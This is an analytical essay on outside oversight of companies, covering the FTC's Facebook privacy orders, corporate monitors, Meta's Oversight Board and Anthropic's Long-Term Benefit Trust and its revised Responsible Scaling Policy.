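Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and once a year they must certify compliance with the whole order. A false certificate exposes the signer to civil and criminal penalties. But Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, his staff's certificates and summary reports, so prosecutors would probably struggle to prove that he knowingly signed a false certificate.

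The rules for the assessor address some of the weaknesses of the earlier system. Facebook must hand over all relevant material unless it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege. The assessor may not base a finding mainly on managers' assurances, and must give the FTC its working documents on request. The order does not require anyone to publish the assessments. The three commissioners in the majority wrote in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) that the FTC could also terminate an assessor who did poor work. The order does not expressly give the FTC that power, but the FTC must approve the assessor for each assessment and could refuse the next time.

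### The dissents and the majority's reply

Chopra objected mainly that the order regulated paperwork. Before launching a product that posed a serious privacy risk, Facebook had to describe the risk, its safeguards and any alternatives it had rejected, but could then launch the product anyway. He compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. The assessor had to judge whether the programme was effective, but the order set no benchmark for this. Chopra also objected that the FTC had released Facebook's executives from liability without citing any sworn testimony from Zuckerberg.

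The other dissenter was Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, whose dismissal from the FTC later led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. MIT Technology Review reported that she wanted to take both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court and complained that the settlement left the public uninformed.

The majority answered that the FTC could obtain only what it could win in court or negotiate. Simons and colleagues argued that no judge was likely to reorganise Facebook's board, because the FTC could not prove that its structure was illegal. The largest penalty a court had awarded in an FTC consumer protection case was $168 million, against the broadcaster Dish Network, although the theoretical maximum in that case exceeded $727 billion. Simons and colleagues also valued the overlap between the committee, the two sets of certificates, the assessor and the FTC, because one check might reveal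 a problem that the others missed.

The majority was probably right about the board, since a company can agree to changes that a court would not impose. Its scepticism about large penalties looks less justified now. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That was a state case seven years later, so it does not prove that the FTC could have won as much in 2019.

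### The assessor's findings and the 2023 proposal

On 3 May 2023 the FTC proposed a much stricter order. It said that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme, and it accused the company of failing to run an effective one, as both the 2012 and 2020 orders required. It also accused Facebook of deception. The company had promised to cut off apps' access to users' private data after 90 days without use, but the FTC said some apps kept receiving it. The FTC also alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids, a chat service for children under 13, had let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. The Messenger Kids allegations cover December 2017 to July 2019, before the privacy committee existed, so they are not evidence that the committee failed. The data sharing with apps allegedly continued after the new order took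 effect.

The proposal would have barred Meta from using minors' data to target advertising or feed its algorithms. It would also have stopped Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. That would have given the assessor, whose role is to evaluate and report, the power to delay a launch, which the directors' committee lacks.

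At a hearing in November 2024, Meta's lawyer told the commissioners that the company vigorously disputed the FTC's factual allegations (FTC (2024)). Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because the FTC redacted parts of the public version of its order proposing the changes. But the assessor's findings did lead to regulatory action, which the PricewaterhouseCoopers assessments apparently had not. No comparable evidence is public about the privacy committee. The order does not require the committee to publish its minutes or advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever challenged management.

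### Meta's challenge to the FTC's power

The legal dispute is over who writes and amends the standard, the fourth of the six questions to ask of any board. Facebook's settlement put the $5 billion penalty in a court order and most of the privacy terms in a separate FTC order (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The FTC argues that it can change its own order after giving Meta a chance to respond. Meta argues that the privacy terms are part of a settlement that only the court can reopen.

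Meta answered the proposal in April 2024, after the FTC had repeatedly extended the deadline (FTC docket, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025)). In the meantime it went to court twice, claiming in one suit that the FTC's proceeding violated the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit refused to halt the proceeding in March 2024, finding that none of Meta's five constitutional claims had "a likelihood of success" (Mehrotra (2024)).

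Meta's other case, about jurisdiction, has gone better. Judge Kelly first ruled that he could not intervene, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him on 16 May 2025 and allowed Meta to pursue its challenge in his court (Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025)). The FTC had decided in January 2025 that it had authority to modify such orders (FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025)). A judge paused the constitutional suit in July because the jurisdiction case would probably settle it too (Mealey's *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes* (2025)).

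The dispute was still before the court in November 2026, when Meta's lawyer argued that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). Meta cannot weaken the order by itself, but more than three years after the FTC's proposal, it is still unresolved whether the FTC can strengthen the order without Meta's consent. A settlement that spelled out how either side could amend it might have avoided much of this delay.

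### Monitors in criminal settlements

When a company settles a criminal case over an offence such as bribery or money laundering, prosecutors may similarly require it to accept a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks for several years whether it is fixing the problems. Typically the company proposes candidates, the Justice Department chooses one, and the company pays the monitor. The monitor reports to both and recommends changes, which the company must usually adopt unless it can justify an alternative.

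The public rarely sees these reports. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that had let drug traffickers launder money, and to accept a monitor for five years. A customer with a mortgage complaint later asked to read one of the monitor's reports, and in 2016 a federal judge ordered the release of an edited version. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, and in July 2017 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the report could stay secret. The court held that the public's right to see documents that help judges do their work did not cover this report, because the judge had no continuing duty to supervise the agreement unless someone showed misconduct.

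The case for secrecy resembles the case for keeping INPO's plant evaluations private, and a published list of a bank's weak controls could also help money launderers. But secrecy means customers and investors must trust prosecutors to act on what a monitor finds.

In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division made monitors harder to impose by telling prosecutors to require one only if the expected benefits outweighed the cost and the burden on the company. It also capped monitors' hourly fees, made them submit budgets for approval and required at least two meetings a year between the monitor, the company and prosecutors. These limits respond to the fair complaint that a monitor who bills by the hour can profit from finding more to examine. They also give companies and prosecutors more ways to restrict an inquiry by limiting its budget, as the accounting firms did to the Public Oversight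 Board.

### The auditor in Meta's 2026 child-safety settlement

Meta accepted another outside overseer on 26 August 2026, when it settled claims that Facebook and Instagram had harmed children and teenagers. The agreement ended a federal trial that 29 states had brought. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years. The total could rise to $17.1 billion, depending partly on whether other social media companies accept comparable terms.

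Meta and a committee of the participating states jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor checks Meta's compliance, publishes summaries of its reports, and reviews Meta's plans for correcting serious failures, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. The auditor has broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the states' attorneys general (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026)). Only the states and the court can make Meta comply, so the auditor is an evaluator rather than a standards board.

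This auditor has a much clearer standard to apply than the FTC's assessor. By default, Meta has to limit teenagers to two hours a day on its platforms and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It must also respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. An auditor can use the company's data to check whether it meets these requirements. The Oregon Department of Justice says the auditor and the states will also check whether the changes work as intended, which is harder to judge.

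Jackson reports that some critics were concerned that the states had won concessions in the settlement that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order had imposed them. If the critics are right, Meta's consent allowed the auditor to enforce rules that legislators could not have enacted.

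## Meta's Oversight Board: binding on single posts, advisory on policy

Facebook set up its Oversight Board voluntarily in 2019, after years of criticism over what it removed and what it left online. Mark Zuckerberg explained that Facebook "should not make so many important decisions" about free expression and safety on its own, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post. It can only advise on the rules Meta applies to billions of others, though Meta must respond to its advice.

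### The company, the trust and the board

Facebook put a trust between itself and the board so that it would not pay or dismiss the members directly. The trust owns a small company that signs the members' contracts and employs the staff. Harris (2019), in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, announced a first payment of $130 million, which Facebook expected to last about six years. Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, but the trust deed, as published by the Oversight Board (2026), requires it to pay nothing more except some insurance premiums.

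Meta appoints between three and six individual trustees, who earn at least $200,000 a year. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School among the current trustees. A trustee's first term lasts two years, and each later term lasts three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign without giving a reason, but only in the last six months of a term or the opening months of a later one. An amendment in December 2025 apparently lengthened that opening period from six months to twelve, which would let Meta dismiss a trustee at will during half of any three-year term.

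Board members have better protection. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), they serve up to three staggered three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. Meta chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other founding members, but it has since withdrawn from the process. A committee of the board now proposes candidates, the members vote on them, and the trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority. Meta still influences appointments indirectly by choosing the trustees.

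Meta can amend the charter only if a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board agree. But it can rewrite its content policies at any time, and those policies are the main standard the board applies, together with Meta's stated values and human rights norms on free expression.

### From an appeal to a decision

Meta took down a video that Taiwanese authorities had posted to warn people about scams. A founding member of the Oversight Board uses the case in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* to show what a binding decision can do.

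The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) set the timetable for such cases. A user who has lost an appeal to Meta has 15 days to apply to the board, and a committee of members has up to 90 days to decide whether to take the case. If it does, a panel of five, including at least one member from the region concerned, reads the user's statement and Meta's explanation. Every panellist must vote. The full board then sees the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote. The board aims to publish its decision within 90 days of announcing that it has taken the case, and Meta has seven days to carry it out. In the Taiwanese case, the board overturned the removal, and Meta reversed its decision.

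The board can also order Meta to remove a post that Meta had decided to leave up. It did this with a deepfake video of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees.

| What the board issues | What Meta must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A decision on a post | Restore, remove or label the post, unless that could break the law | Seven days |
| The same decision, where identical posts appear in a similar context | Act on them if Meta judges that it has the technical and operational capacity | Promptly |
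| A recommendation or policy advisory opinion | Consider it and reply in public, without having to accept it | 60 days |

A standard case can take more than six months without anyone missing a deadline. Urgent cases can go through a faster procedure that lasts at most 30 days. Meta can request it when it refers a case, or the co-chairs can choose it with Meta's consent.

The decisions also have a weaker legal basis than the word "binding" suggests. The charter calls them binding, but the trust deed, which takes precedence, records only Meta's commitment that it intends to follow them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the rulings "technically bind no one", though it accepts that they have real effects. No regulator can fine Meta for ignoring the board, whereas the FTC can fine Meta for breaching the agency's privacy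 order.

### A recommendation that Meta has not met

The board often attaches recommendations to its decisions. Meta has a duty to respond to them, but one on elections shows how little that duty can achieve. After failures in Meta's handling of Brazil's October 2022 presidential election, the board asked the company to build a framework to measure how well its election work performs and to publish the results.

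Four years after that election, the Oversight Board (2026) said Meta still had no public measures of how effective its enforcement was or where it failed. Meta often publishes totals, such as how many accounts it has removed, but a large total could mean that it caught many fraudulent accounts or wrongly removed many genuine ones.

The board made this complaint on 20 October 2026, after two new failures. Meta had temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, shortly before the American midterm elections. It apologised two days later and blamed automated systems reacting to unusually heavy activity, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). In Brazil, Meta had mistakenly switched off some of President Lula's campaign advertisements before a runoff. Meta denied favouring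 either candidate, and Brazil's top electoral court gave it 24 hours to prove it was treating the candidates equally.

The board had no comparable power. Its bylaws let users appeal decisions about individual posts, photos, videos and comments, but postpone appeals about whole accounts and advertisements to an unspecified date. Meta could have referred either dispute to the board, but without a referral the board could only issue a statement.

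### How much of the advice Meta takes

The Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* by two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026). By the board's count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

"In part" can describe very different amounts of change. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* describes the same 75% as the share that led Meta to make "at least some changes". In its 2022 opinion on Meta's special treatment of prominent users, the board made 32 recommendations, and Meta agreed in March 2023 to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part. The share Meta accepted is therefore 81% if partial adoption counts, but only 34% otherwise.

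Counts also depend on whether they measure promises or results. Meta can report a recommendation as accepted as soon as it decides to act, whereas the board looks for published evidence that the change has happened. Meta and the board can also disagree about what a recommendation required. A reader who accepts Meta's activity totals as election metrics might count the recommendation on those metrics as partly met, but the board does not. Every count also gives a small change in wording the same weight as a change that affects millions of users.

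The 75% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that Meta acts on much of the board's advice, but weak evidence that the board changes what matters most. The figure also comes from an organisation with an interest in reporting a high number.

### The Trump suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and then asked the board to review the decision. The Independent called the case the board's biggest so far and reported that more than 9,000 people and groups had sent comments. Critics suspected that Facebook had set up the board to avoid making such decisions itself.

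In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company had been wrong to make it indefinite, because its rules contained no such penalty. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that its rules supported. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, wrote new rules for public figures during unrest, and let Trump return in early 2023.

The board thus made Facebook follow a clearer standard, though Facebook still wrote the standard and chose the penalty. Facebook also refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the design of Facebook's products had amplified Trump's posts. The charter gives the board power over posts and how Meta labels them, but not over the systems that determine how many people see them.

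### What Facebook left out about cross-check

Facebook also failed to mention its cross-check programme when it referred the Trump case to the board. The programme gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before Facebook enforced its rules against them. The board learned that cross-check was relevant only after it asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook then told the board that the programme affected a "small number of decisions".

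In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check had covered about 5.8 million users in 2020. Some were exempt from enforcement, and others could leave up posts that broke the rules pending a review that often never came. The board concluded the next month that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about the program. Facebook conceded that its description could seem misleading, but said the numbers looked small to teams handling millions of decisions a day.

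Meta then asked the board how to improve cross-check and how to balance equal treatment against the need for flexibility. In December 2022 the board replied that the programme seemed designed more to serve Meta's business than to protect human rights, which Meta had claimed was its aim. That opinion contained the 32 recommendations.

The board had a right to ask for information, but it couldn't ask about figures it did not know existed. Unlike the Bangladesh Accord, it has no inspectors to check what the company tells it. The bylaws still allow Meta to decline a request if it decides that the board does not reasonably need the information, or for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons. Many of those grounds are sensible, but Meta decides whether they apply.

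Cross-check can also protect people whom automated systems might silence by mistake. In October 2026 the board asked why Meta had not put the No Kings accounts on the programme, which would have required a human to review the case before Meta deactivated them.

### The January 2025 changes

Meta has sometimes asked the board for advice before a major policy change, but it is not obliged to. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax its rules on hate speech, and stop looking for many kinds of violation unless a user reported them. Engadget reports that Meta did not consult the board.

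Zuckerberg defended the changes by saying the old system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to TheWrap. The board has often objected to wrongful removals itself, so it could hardly dismiss that complaint. But in April 2025 it criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for not saying whether the company had first studied their effects on human rights. By then the new rules were in force. The board could not restore the old policy and had to judge posts against the new one, though it could give human rights norms particular weight.

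Meta had introduced Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to other people's posts, in place of fact-checkers. In November 2025 it did ask the board which countries it should leave out of a wider launch. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, describes the board's March 2026 answer. The board urged Meta to exclude or take great care with repressive states, countries at war and countries approaching major elections. It also doubted that notes could be the main remedy for misinformation, because they appeared slowly and few of them reached users.

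The board "neither endorses nor opposes" Meta's expansion of Community Notes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported that by September 2026 Meta was planning tests in 16 Latin American countries and the board was again warning of the risks. Meta had consulted the board this time, but it remained free to decide where to launch.

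### Money, staff and members in 2026

By spring 2026 Meta had paid the board more than $280 million in total. Two years earlier it had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. According to Platformer's sources, Meta had already made a large cut for 2026 and signalled further cuts for the next two years. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions.

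Meta was cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure, so the reductions may not have been a punishment. On 28 May the board announced that new money would secure its work through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* gives the amount as $13 million, less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 promise. Board co-chair Carozza added in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had agreed to keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations.

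The board is also smaller than its founders planned. Facebook promised 40 members in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) and expected the trust to employ 30 to 40 staff (Fortune, 2020). The board later decided that 26 members were enough, and by July 2026 it had 20 (Oversight Board, 2026).

The board would depend less on Meta if it had other customers, and some AI companies have privately shown interest, according to Engadget. But the board can't work for them until Meta consents to changes in the board's legal documents. Meta consented when the trust funded a separate body to settle content disputes in Europe. By April 2026 it had not done so for AI companies, some of which are now its competitors. Meta has a legitimate concern, since board members have received confidential briefings about its systems.

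Meta's payments to the trust are irrevocable, so the trust already holds the money for the board's current work. This makes it harder for Meta to stop an inquiry by withholding money, as the accounting firms did to the Public Oversight Board. The payments do not protect the board when the money runs out. So far there is little public sign that the threat of losing funding has made members more cautious. They sharply criticised Meta's election work in October 2026, five months after accepting the new funds. Outsiders cannot see whether the threat has affected which cases members choose.

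### The critics and the members' reply

Platformer wrote of the board's first five years that "few are satisfied with the result". One common complaint is that the board is too slow and decides too few cases. It has published around 40 decisions a year while receiving millions of requests, so nearly everyone who appeals gets no ruling. Its defenders can answer that, like a supreme court, it picks cases that might guide many others. But the cases can do this only if Meta chooses to apply their lessons more widely.

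The older charge is that the board shields Meta from criticism. Suzanne Nossel, then head of the free-speech group PEN America, said in 2021 that Facebook would not have created the board unless it was good for business. She also gave Facebook credit for the trust and the independent trustees, and later joined the board herself. The board's refusal to decide Trump's penalty on Facebook's behalf and its criticism of the 2025 changes both count against the charge. But Meta can benefit from having a respected critic even when it rejects the criticism, particularly if the public overestimates the critic's power.

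Members concede much of this. Yoshino and Lemos call the board "far from perfect", though they recommend its main features to AI companies. The founding member who wrote for Just Security accepts that relying on a single funder is a weakness, but denies that it has compromised the board's independence. The member proposes a fund that the whole industry pays into and a right for the board to present its annual report directly to Meta's directors. Shareholders would also receive the report before their annual meeting, so they could ask why Meta had rejected particular recommendations.

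## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors and can remove them. The trust falls short of a full standards board because it cannot overrule the decisions of those directors or their managers, and it leaves the directors to judge whether Anthropic has kept its commitments. Meta's Oversight Board has nearly the opposite powers, since it can overrule the company about a single post but has no influence over who runs it.

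Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to give directors the "accountability and incentives" to strike that balance when a decision could affect people far outside the company. Outsiders knew the arrangement mainly from short descriptions by the company and its lawyers until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic made much more public by releasing the registration statement it had to file with the SEC before selling shares to the public.

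### The trustees

The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. The sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", the company said when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic recruited Richard Fontaine for his national security experience. When Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

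In 2023 Anthropic gave the trustees one-year terms, compared with fourteen years for a governor of the Federal Reserve. The other trustees decide on renewals, so short terms are less dangerous than they would be if the chief executive did. Shah has served since the beginning, but a trust with one-year terms can lose experienced members quickly, as this one did. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with his work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post in AI safety. The trust then had three members for more than a year.

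Christiano was one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. The trustees who have joined since come from government, law and economics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's main job is to pick directors, so it needs people who can judge them. It also needs people who can recognize when a technical assurance from the company is weak, which a former central banker probably couldn't do without asking someone else.

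The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees, like the directors, must use their powers to combine the pursuit of profit with the company's mission. They are therefore not free to put safety above everything else. Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. A trustee who wanted to halt the business for the public's sake would have to consider the risk of a lawsuit from the company or its investors.

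### Seven seats and a majority of one

The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and carries no vote on most matters. The share lets the trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, though it needs a board committee's consent for one of the four.

| Seats | Who elects the director |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of a board committee |
| 3 | Other voting shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |

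With the fourth seat, the trust has four of the seven directors, a bare majority. If the committee withholds its consent, the trust has three directors and the founders can elect three, so neither side has a majority.

The trust took nearly three years to gain a majority on Anthropic's board. In 2023, Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, in stages that depended on time and on how much money the company had raised. In December 2023, the trust had the right to choose one of five directors. It made its first appointment, the software executive Jay Kreps, the following May. Critics took the empty seats as a sign that the trust existed mainly on paper. The trust gained its majority on 14 April 2026, more than a year before Anthropic's September 2027 deadline, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston,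 a business ethics professor who reviewed the old criticism before the public offering, answered "Kinda" to his own question about whether the trust really elected a majority.

### The founders' share

Anthropic created another special share, the Class F share, for its founders. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders can therefore decide any general vote, even if every other shareholder opposes them.

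Anthropic has five classes of share in all, and only one of them is for the public.

| Class | Holder | Main voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| E | Employees other than founders | A few special matters |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
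| T | The trust | Election and removal of four directors |

Anthropic defends the founders' share by saying the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The share protects the company from investors who might want to replace cautious managers with bolder ones, but it also protects the managers themselves. Unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal of money at stake. Each held more than 240 million Class A shares in September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the price Anthropic later set for its public offering, though they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

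The founders' control would end after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. Anthropic would then cancel the Class E and Class F shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and the whole process would take at least 540 days from that point. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that after the transition, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. The trust would then be much stronger, but Anthropic expects AI to change the world within a few years, and the founders may well still be in control when the most important decisions arise.

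### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that it could be amended, and a 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance listed three ways to do so. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. Until the trust had the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against trustees who misused their powers. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

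Anthropic did not publish the size of the supermajority that investors needed to abolish the trust. This was one of the most important details about the trust, because if the threshold was low enough, a few large investors could have removed the body that was supposed to resist them. Fortune (2026) described a paper that compared Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's and judged Anthropic's better, but the same article called the investors' power a "kill switch".

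The registration statement partly answered this worry. Amazon and Google, whose stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, hold Class N shares with almost no votes, so they are poorly placed to lead a shareholder vote against the trust. But the founders gained the power over the trust that outside investors lost. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. Employees' votes on these special matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more weight to those who have given up some of their own gain. But these employees also work for the founders, and OpenAI's staff were among those who pressed for Sam Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023.

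Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. Even if it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on its public benefit purpose. This protection is limited. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts think the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, the people the public benefit is supposed to help cannot sue. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how the directors balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, that is about 24,000 shares.

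### What the trust cannot do

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said in December 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove "the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the 2026 prospectus to change that. The trust would have to work through the directors, which would be difficult. If the three directors whom the founders can elect supported the chief executive, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him, and one of those four took office only with a board committee's consent.

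If the trust's directors refused to act, the trust could replace them and try again, but the founders and employees could meanwhile move to overrule it. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured investors during OpenAI's crisis that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for shareholders. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat. Anthropic has since made a repeat less likely by strengthening the founders' position, which is a weakness of the design for anyone who wants the trust to be able to resist them.

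The trust also has no direct power to stop a release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another company official decided whether a model was safe enough to release, then had to share their decision and the evidence with the directors and the trust before going ahead. This gave the trustees a chance to object, but Anthropic did not need their approval. The trust does not choose the evaluators who test the models, including the embedded evaluators, who are outsiders Anthropic has agreed to let work inside the company.

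The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October 2026 consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders the trust exists to check, on the nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have consisted of independent directors.

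### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It sorted AI models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous their abilities were, and set security measures and other safeguards for each level. If the dangers of Anthropic's models grew faster than its safeguards improved, the company would have to pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

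The first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI recklessly. Later versions let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without similar protection. Even with these exceptions, outsiders could compare the company's conduct with a fairly definite rule.

Anthropic could also change the rule. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for the third safety level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before having to meet it. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since few companies can stop a determined employee with privileged access.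 But when a company changes a commitment a week before it applies, outsiders have little basis for predicting what it will do when the next one becomes inconvenient.

The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In place of the old rule, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, submit some of those reports to outside review, and publish safety goals and grade its own progress toward them.

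Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its influence over research and policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also thought the science of testing models had turned out less clear than it had hoped in 2023. A model could come close to a danger threshold without anyone being able to show whether it had crossed it. Some of the safeguards planned for the highest levels were probably impossible for any company to put in place without government help.

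Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had seen a draft. He welcomed the extra reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. If the promise was never meant to hold against competition, it offered much less protection than many readers had supposed.

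Both sides have a point, and they disagree mainly about what a pause would achieve. Stopping alone might reduce the total danger very little if Anthropic's competitors carried on, but if a pause by a leading company would push governments or other developers to act, giving up the promise lost some of that benefit. No one has tested either prediction. Anthropic's account of the thresholds is persuasive, but it is a better argument for improving them than for dropping the duty to stop.

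The trust had a small part in this decision. Since 2023, the policy had required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust, so the trustees could give an opinion on version 3.0 but could not veto it. The directors they had chosen did not yet hold a majority on the board, which came about seven weeks later. The trust could now elect directors who wanted to restore the old promise, but that is a slow and drastic way to reverse a policy change, and it would be of little use if the company made the next change a week before a release.

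A company can avoid breaking a commitment by amending it first, which leaves an overseer no violation to find. Other companies in comparable positions have had less freedom to make such changes. Meta needs the agreement of its Oversight Board and the board's trustees to amend the board's charter, though not to change its content rules, and Murdoch needed the government's consent to change the rules that protected editors at The Times. Anthropic could give the trust a veto over any change that weakens the safety policy and leave the company's board free to strengthen it. The risk is that trustees with little technical knowledge might keep an outdated test in force. A milder alternative is a waiting period of several months before a weaker rule takes effect, which would at least have kept the May 2025 change from taking effect when it did.

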